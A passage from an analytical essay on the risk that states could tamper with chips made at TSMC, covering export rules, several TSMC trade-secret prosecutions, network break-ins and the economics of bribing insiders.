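A government can avoid the problem of exposure by announcing what it wants. To catch smugglers, the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a location verification mechanism before they are exported. In the simplest method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves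 that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server.

Recent Nvidia processors already contain suitable keys, and in late 2025 the company said it had developed optional software that estimates location in this way. This requires nothing unusual from the foundry. Even if a future law required a new circuit, Nvidia would add it to the layout and TSMC would make the chip its customer ordered, which would not be tampering.

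Tracking functions and kill switches can be unpopular even when they are openly declared. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, it cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. The following week, Nvidia argued that deliberate back doors and kill switches would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip as a precedent. The US government promoted that encryption chip in 1993 and planned to hold copies of the keys. Security experts attacked the plan, few people bought the chip, and the government gave it up within a few years. A buyer can refuse a declared feature, or at least demand a lower price, and may suspect that the circuit also does something undeclared.

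The US government can also restrict China's use of AI processors without altering the chips. Under the November 2026 rule, a data-centre operator needs a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in American export rules. That equals about 760 H200 processors. Operators must keep track of their customers, but TSMC can make the same processor for everyone.

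These measures can help keep computing power from China, so they remove one possible motive for a trojan. They would not help a government spy on a Chinese laboratory or shut down its computers at the start of a war, because a laboratory that knew of such a feature would not install the chip. A government with those aims would still need secrecy, and might prefer recruiting an insider to compelling managers, who could take it to court.

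## States that penetrate the foundry

A state can recruit a TSMC employee without the managers' knowledge, so it does not have to persuade or threaten them, and they cannot warn customers. Taiwanese prosecutors have charged several people with stealing TSMC's secrets from inside the company, one of whom was allegedly recruited for the Chinese military. Hackers have also broken into Taiwanese chip companies and one of TSMC's suppliers. These cases involved theft or disruption, and nobody has reported an altered chip in any of them.

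States other than China also place people in companies. Documents that Snowden leaked and The Intercept published in 2014 described undercover NSA staff working in or with commercial firms, though they did not show that any worked at a foundry. Most public evidence about Taiwan's chip industry concerns China.

### The deputy manager and the recruiter

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors charged Chen Chih-chien, a former deputy manager at TSMC, with copying 21 company documents to use in China. Some covered methods that Taiwan classifies as national core technology. The prosecutors asked for seven years in prison, according to *Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026).

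They say that a middleman surnamed Huang recruited Chen for Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese citizen with a Hong Kong passport. Ding allegedly took orders from the Nanning station of the Political Work Department, part of the commission that runs China's armed forces. TechSoda's *Ex-TSMC Manager Indicted for Stealing 21 Trade Secrets for China* reports that Ding had been visiting Taiwan since 2018, ostensibly for business, tourism or religious exchanges between worshippers of the sea goddess Mazu.

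Between May 2023 and February 2024, Ding and Chen allegedly planned a company in China called CSMAC to analyse chipmaking materials. Chen wrote a "Blue Ocean Plan" to staff it with Taiwanese engineers. The indictment also describes a plan to infiltrate Taiwan's chip industry and later bring people back to CSMAC, according to 吳 (2026), in *台積電前副理淪共諜！「藍海計畫」竊21件機密 遭起訴求刑7年*. If so, the plan was to put people inside Taiwanese companies as well as hire them away.

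Chen allegedly took the documents home to study so that Chinese investors and technical experts would take him seriously. TechSoda says he expected a lucrative new job but gives no figure.

Prosecutors say TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every copy before any technology reached China. Reports disagree about how the authorities learned of the case. 吳 writes that TSMC reported it, while Liu Yung-yun writes in *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft* that investigators found the link to Chen among evidence from their case against Ding. Both could be true, since TSMC may have caught an employee breaking its rules without learning who had recruited him.

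Investigators searched five locations on 28 May 2026, more than two years after the alleged planning ended. The press reports do not give the date when TSMC recovered the documents, so they do not show how quickly its monitoring worked. Recovering them also could not remove what Chen had learned from them.

Two days after the indictment, a court ordered Chen detained for three months. Chen had admitted the offence, but the judges feared he would flee or coordinate his story with Huang, who was still at large, according to *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (林, 2026). Ding had died in February, before prosecutors could charge him in this case.

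The court said the offence carried at least three years in prison. Taiwan's National Security Act sets a minimum of five years for stealing core technology on behalf of China or another foreign power, and three years for taking it for use abroad. Prosecutors therefore seem to have chosen the lesser charge, perhaps because Ding's death made it harder to prove who Chen was working for.

Prosecutors call this the first case under the act to involve an attempt to leak core chip technology to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026). They had already used the act in August 2025, in a case that involved a Japanese company, so Domino Theory's *Taiwan issues first national security indictment for TSMC leak to China* is wrong to call this the act's first use against corporate espionage in the chip industry.

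### The theft for Tokyo Electron

Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chipmaking machines. From August 2023 he asked two former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, then photographed the screens with his phone, according to 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The files included secrets about etching, a step in making 2-nanometre chips. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that Chen wanted to improve his new employer's machines so that TSMC would buy more of them.

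TSMC detected unusual activity, investigated, and reported the theft on 8 July 2025, about 23 months after it began. Prosecutors charged Chen and the two colleagues that August. In *3 TSMC employees indicted on trade secret theft charges*, Hsieh, Chang and Wu (2025) describe the case as the first of its kind under the National Security Act.

The prosecutors then found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage. Hsieh and Wu (2026) report in *3 men, Tokyo Electron Taiwan indicted over new TSMC trade secret theft* that Chen Li-ming confessed and named another accomplice, Chen Wei-chieh, a TSMC engineer who had no permission to use the database. Between May 2024 and June 2025, he had logged in with the username and password of a colleague who knew nothing about it.

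The Intellectual Property and Commercial Court passed sentence in April 2026, and the Supreme Court rejected the two Chens' appeals on 30 July. The table shows where the case stood that day, according to *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (謝, 2026).

| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Chen Li-ming | Collected the secrets for Tokyo Electron | 10 years, final |
| Chen Wei-chieh | Copied files using a colleague's login | 6 years, final |
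| Wu Ping-chun | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 3 years, final |
| Ko Yi-ping | Opened files for Chen Li-ming | 2 years, final |
| Lu Yi-yin | Deleted pictures of the secrets at Tokyo Electron | 10 months, suspended; appeal pending |
| Tokyo Electron Taiwan | Failed to supervise Chen Li-ming | Suspended fine; must pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the state |

Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the 2-nanometre secrets had reached anyone else. There is no known evidence that a government was behind the theft, but a government could have used the same methods just as effectively.

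### Break-ins over the network

In August 2018 TSMC connected a new machine to its factory network without first scanning it for viruses. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, malware that had spread worldwide the year before. The infection halted production in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, according to Prospect Journal's *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield is Under Threat*. TSMC needed about three days to recover and put its losses at about NT$2.6 billion, or roughly $85 million. Wei, its chief executive, blamed the company's negligence, not hackers.

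The accident showed that software from a supplier could reach production machines in three cities. But the virus made those machines crash, which everyone noticed at once. A saboteur would need the machines to keep running normally while making slightly different chips.

In June 2023 criminals claimed to have stolen TSMC's data and demanded $70 million. (Prospect Journal gives the sum in New Taiwan dollars, apparently by mistake.) The criminals had in fact broken into Kinmax, which supplied TSMC with computer equipment, and taken information about setting up servers. TSMC said the theft had not affected its operations or its customers' data, and stopped exchanging data with Kinmax.

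One of these incidents was an accident and the other was attempted extortion, while the Tokyo Electron theft was the work of a supplier's employee looking for sales. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to have coordinated them, though Prospect Journal suggests they did.

Hackers linked to China have a longer record elsewhere in the industry. In 2020 the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft reported that a group it called Chimera had broken into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies over about two years and stolen chip designs and source code. CyCraft did not name the victims, so it is unclear whether TSMC was one.

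The same group spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, the Dutch chipmaker that later became TSMC's partner in Dresden, according to the newspaper NRC. NXP learned of the break-in only after an airline discovered a similar one. NRC reported only theft. Hackers who can move around a network for that long might also be able to change some files, but a chip designer's network is separate from a foundry's mask-making systems.

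The attempts have continued. In July 2025 the security company Proofpoint reported that three groups it linked to the Chinese state had sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's chip industry that spring. Some senders posed as graduate students looking for jobs. Others pretended to represent an investment firm and wrote to financial analysts who followed the industry. Proofpoint did not establish that the hackers had succeeded.

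### How tampering differs from theft

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged and doesn't disrupt production. Even part of a file may be useful, and a thief who misses something can return for it. A saboteur, by contrast, must get a change past colleagues and tests without lowering yield, because engineers would investigate a drop. The change must also work with little chance to test it first, and the masks and chips may preserve evidence of it for years.

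Theft and tampering also require different information. Chen Chih-chien and the people in the Tokyo Electron case sought TSMC's own methods for making chips. Their thefts do not show that any of them could read a customer's layout, let alone change one. Chimera did steal chip designs, which could help a state decide what to alter, but the state would still need someone or something inside the foundry to make the change.

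Tampering is safer for the culprit than stealing files in one respect. Stolen files are useful only once they reach somebody else, who may keep evidence. Prosecutors caught Chen Wei-chieh because his pictures were in Tokyo Electron's cloud storage. Lu had tried to delete pictures, but the data reappeared for unknown reasons, so she told her employer, which told investigators. A saboteur's altered chips reach the customer in an ordinary delivery, and the customer does not know that they are evidence.

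### What TSMC's monitoring caught and missed

TSMC itself discovered Chen Li-ming's scheme and Chen Chih-chien's copying, which is decent evidence that it watches its staff. In the first case, it went to the authorities despite the publicity. But TSMC was the victim of those thefts. If it found a trojan in a customer's chips, going public would put its business at risk, so it might be much slower to report it.

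The Tokyo Electron case also suggests that employees can do a lot without being caught. Chen Wei-chieh used somebody else's account for 13 months and was identified only through a search of another company's storage. Chen Li-ming's 23 months were about as long as Nvidia takes to release two generations of AI processor. A saboteur with that much time could alter a chip and leave the company before anyone noticed.

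Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that turn up in both. The same method gives a very rough estimate of how many thefts remain undiscovered. Outside investigators found two of the three known schemes, Chen Wei-chieh's and Chen Chih-chien's. TSMC had also caught Chen Chih-chien's, which is half of what the investigators found. If TSMC catches half of all such schemes, and it is known to have caught two, there would be four in total, with one still undiscovered.

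Three cases are far too few for a reliable estimate. The discoveries were also not independent, because TSMC's report led to the search that exposed Chen Wei-chieh. A larger problem is that TSMC and the prosecutors were looking for stolen information. Even if they had caught every thief, that would be weak evidence about the number of saboteurs.

### The employee's choice

TSMC monitors its staff partly because it fears losing customers. But an employee approached by a foreign state will mainly weigh the money offered against the risk of prison.

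The sums paid to the soldiers Ding recruited give some idea of the price. In April 2026 Taiwan's High Court sentenced six serving and retired members of the armed forces to between four and a half and eight and a half years. It confiscated illegal gains of NT$80,000 to NT$500,000 each, or about $2,500 to $15,800, the Taipei Times reported. More than NT$11.12 million had gone to Taiwan to support the network, according to *6 military personnel sentenced to prison in Chinese espionage case* (Liu, Hsieh and Wu, 2026). The Supreme Court has since upheld part of the judgment and sent part back for a new hearing, 吳 writes.

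These payments were too small to justify the risk unless the recruits thought they would probably never be caught. If each would have paid NT$1 million to avoid a year in prison, spying for NT$500,000 at the risk of four and a half years made sense only if the chance of prison seemed lower than about 11%. For NT$80,000 and eight and a half years, the chance had to seem lower than about 1%. The recruits may also have expected more money later, or acted for other reasons.

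A TSMC engineer would probably cost more to bribe. The technician in the earlier example had a job worth $426,000 more than the alternative. If tampering carried ten years in prison, the sentence Chen Li-ming received, and they would pay $150,000 to avoid each year, getting caught would cost the technician about $1.9 million, including the loss of the job. At a 10% chance of getting caught, a bribe of about $193,000 would offset the expected loss. At 1%, about $19,000 would be enough.

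A state that needed a gain of $2.4 billion to justify the risk would hardly notice the cost of a $10 million bribe. An employee with a 10% chance of getting caught would have to stand to lose $100 million to be deterred from taking it. Higher pay and longer prison sentences could not make the loss that large.

TSMC's ruin would hurt the technician a little. If he owned $300,000 of TSMC shares and a scandal would halve their value, a 10% chance of exposure would add $15,000 to the bribe needed. Loyalty might matter more, since many people would refuse to harm their colleagues for any amount, but a recruiter needs to find only one person who would accept.

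Money may not be necessary. Wu and Ko helped a former colleague who said he was trying to win more of TSMC's business for its supplier. A skilled recruiter could likewise hide which government was asking, or make the request sound harmless. The recruiter would have more trouble finding an innocent explanation for secretly changing a customer's chip.

TSMC can do more to stop tampering by ensuring that nobody can alter a design alone. If a state needs to recruit three employees, and each has a 25% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that at least one reports it is about 58%. TSMC's fear of ruin can therefore deter an intruder indirectly, if it leads the company to adopt controls that make the operation likely to fail.

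Large networks are risky for the recruiter too. Ding's first recruits brought in others through their military contacts, and the armed forces' Political Warfare Bureau began to suspect one recruit, Yang Po-chih. Evidence from the investigation later implicated Chen Chih-chien. A state planning sabotage would have good reason to keep its agent at TSMC away from all its other spies.

### A rival that gains from the scandal

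Even if a technician working for China were caught, China could benefit from the scandal's damage to TSMC. Prosecutors say the Blue Ocean Plan was meant to wear down Taiwan's lead in chips over time. According to Domino Theory, Taiwan decided in 2022 to treat chip leaks as a national security matter because it feared it would slowly lose its geopolitical leverage through espionage. A proven trojan could damage customers' trust much faster than hiring away engineers could reduce TSMC's technical lead.

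The commercial gain to China would be modest. American designers leaving TSMC would go to Samsung or Intel, not to SMIC, though Chinese designers might buy more from Chinese foundries. The political gain could be larger, since other countries might care less about defending Taiwan.

In the earlier example, a state faced expected retaliation of $10 billion, about 4% of China's official defence budget for 2025, once a trojan became public. Beijing would gain overall if it valued the damage to TSMC and Taiwan at more than that. Someone in Beijing could easily argue that the damage would be worth more, but it would be hard to predict whether customers would leave or only demand new controls.

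A state that wanted a scandal could also choose when it broke, by planting a crude change and arranging for a respected laboratory abroad to find it, perhaps shortly before a Taiwanese election. An unsupported accusation would take less effort, as the Supermicro affair showed. A real altered chip would be much harder for TSMC to deny, but it would also give investigators something to trace.

Export controls meant to hold back Chinese AI reduce one of Beijing's reasons for wanting TSMC's chips to be safe, because they make tampering less dangerous for China. Chinese companies cannot legally buy Nvidia's newest processors, so a trojan in one would mostly affect the United States and its allies. The stricter US rule for foundries has also led TSMC to halt many orders for advanced chips that Chinese companies design themselves, unless the customer obtains a US licence.

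China still uses many chips made by TSMC. Xiaomi and other Chinese phone makers use processors that Qualcomm and MediaTek design and TSMC makes. Chinese cars and household appliances contain chips from TSMC's older processes. A saboteur could avoid tampering with most of these chips by choosing a product made only for American data centres, but a general loss of trust in TSMC would still disrupt Chinese manufacturers that had no other supplier.

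### What still holds Beijing back

The Ding investigation gives Beijing some reason to fear being identified. Taiwanese prosecutors named a specific military office and traced payments. They never had to prove Ding's role in court, but a government considering sanctions needs less evidence than a judge does. The states behind the earlier espionage cases faced few consequences, though Washington would probably treat sabotage of American data centres far more seriously than the theft of documents.

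If investigators traced a trojan to China, the scandal could increase American support for Taiwan. Even if they failed, customers might press TSMC to move more production to Arizona. That could weaken the silicon shield, as Beijing might want, but it would also put more of the world's chipmaking under American control.

China also has easier ways into a data centre than tampering with its chips. Hackers can look for flaws in the software, choose a single target and withdraw if something goes wrong. A trojan built into a chip could take years to prepare, might end up in the wrong computers, and could become useless when the owner replaced the chips. It would be attractive mainly where software attacks had failed or where China wanted access that an update could not remove.

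Perhaps the best reason for Beijing not to tamper with the chips is that it has more to gain from stealing TSMC's secrets. China's foundries are still behind TSMC, and an employee who copies documents could help them for years. A tampering scandal would bring new controls and a search for spies, which could end that access. This reason would weaken if Chinese foundries caught up, because TSMC's secrets would be worth less to them and they could more easily win the customers it lost in a scandal.
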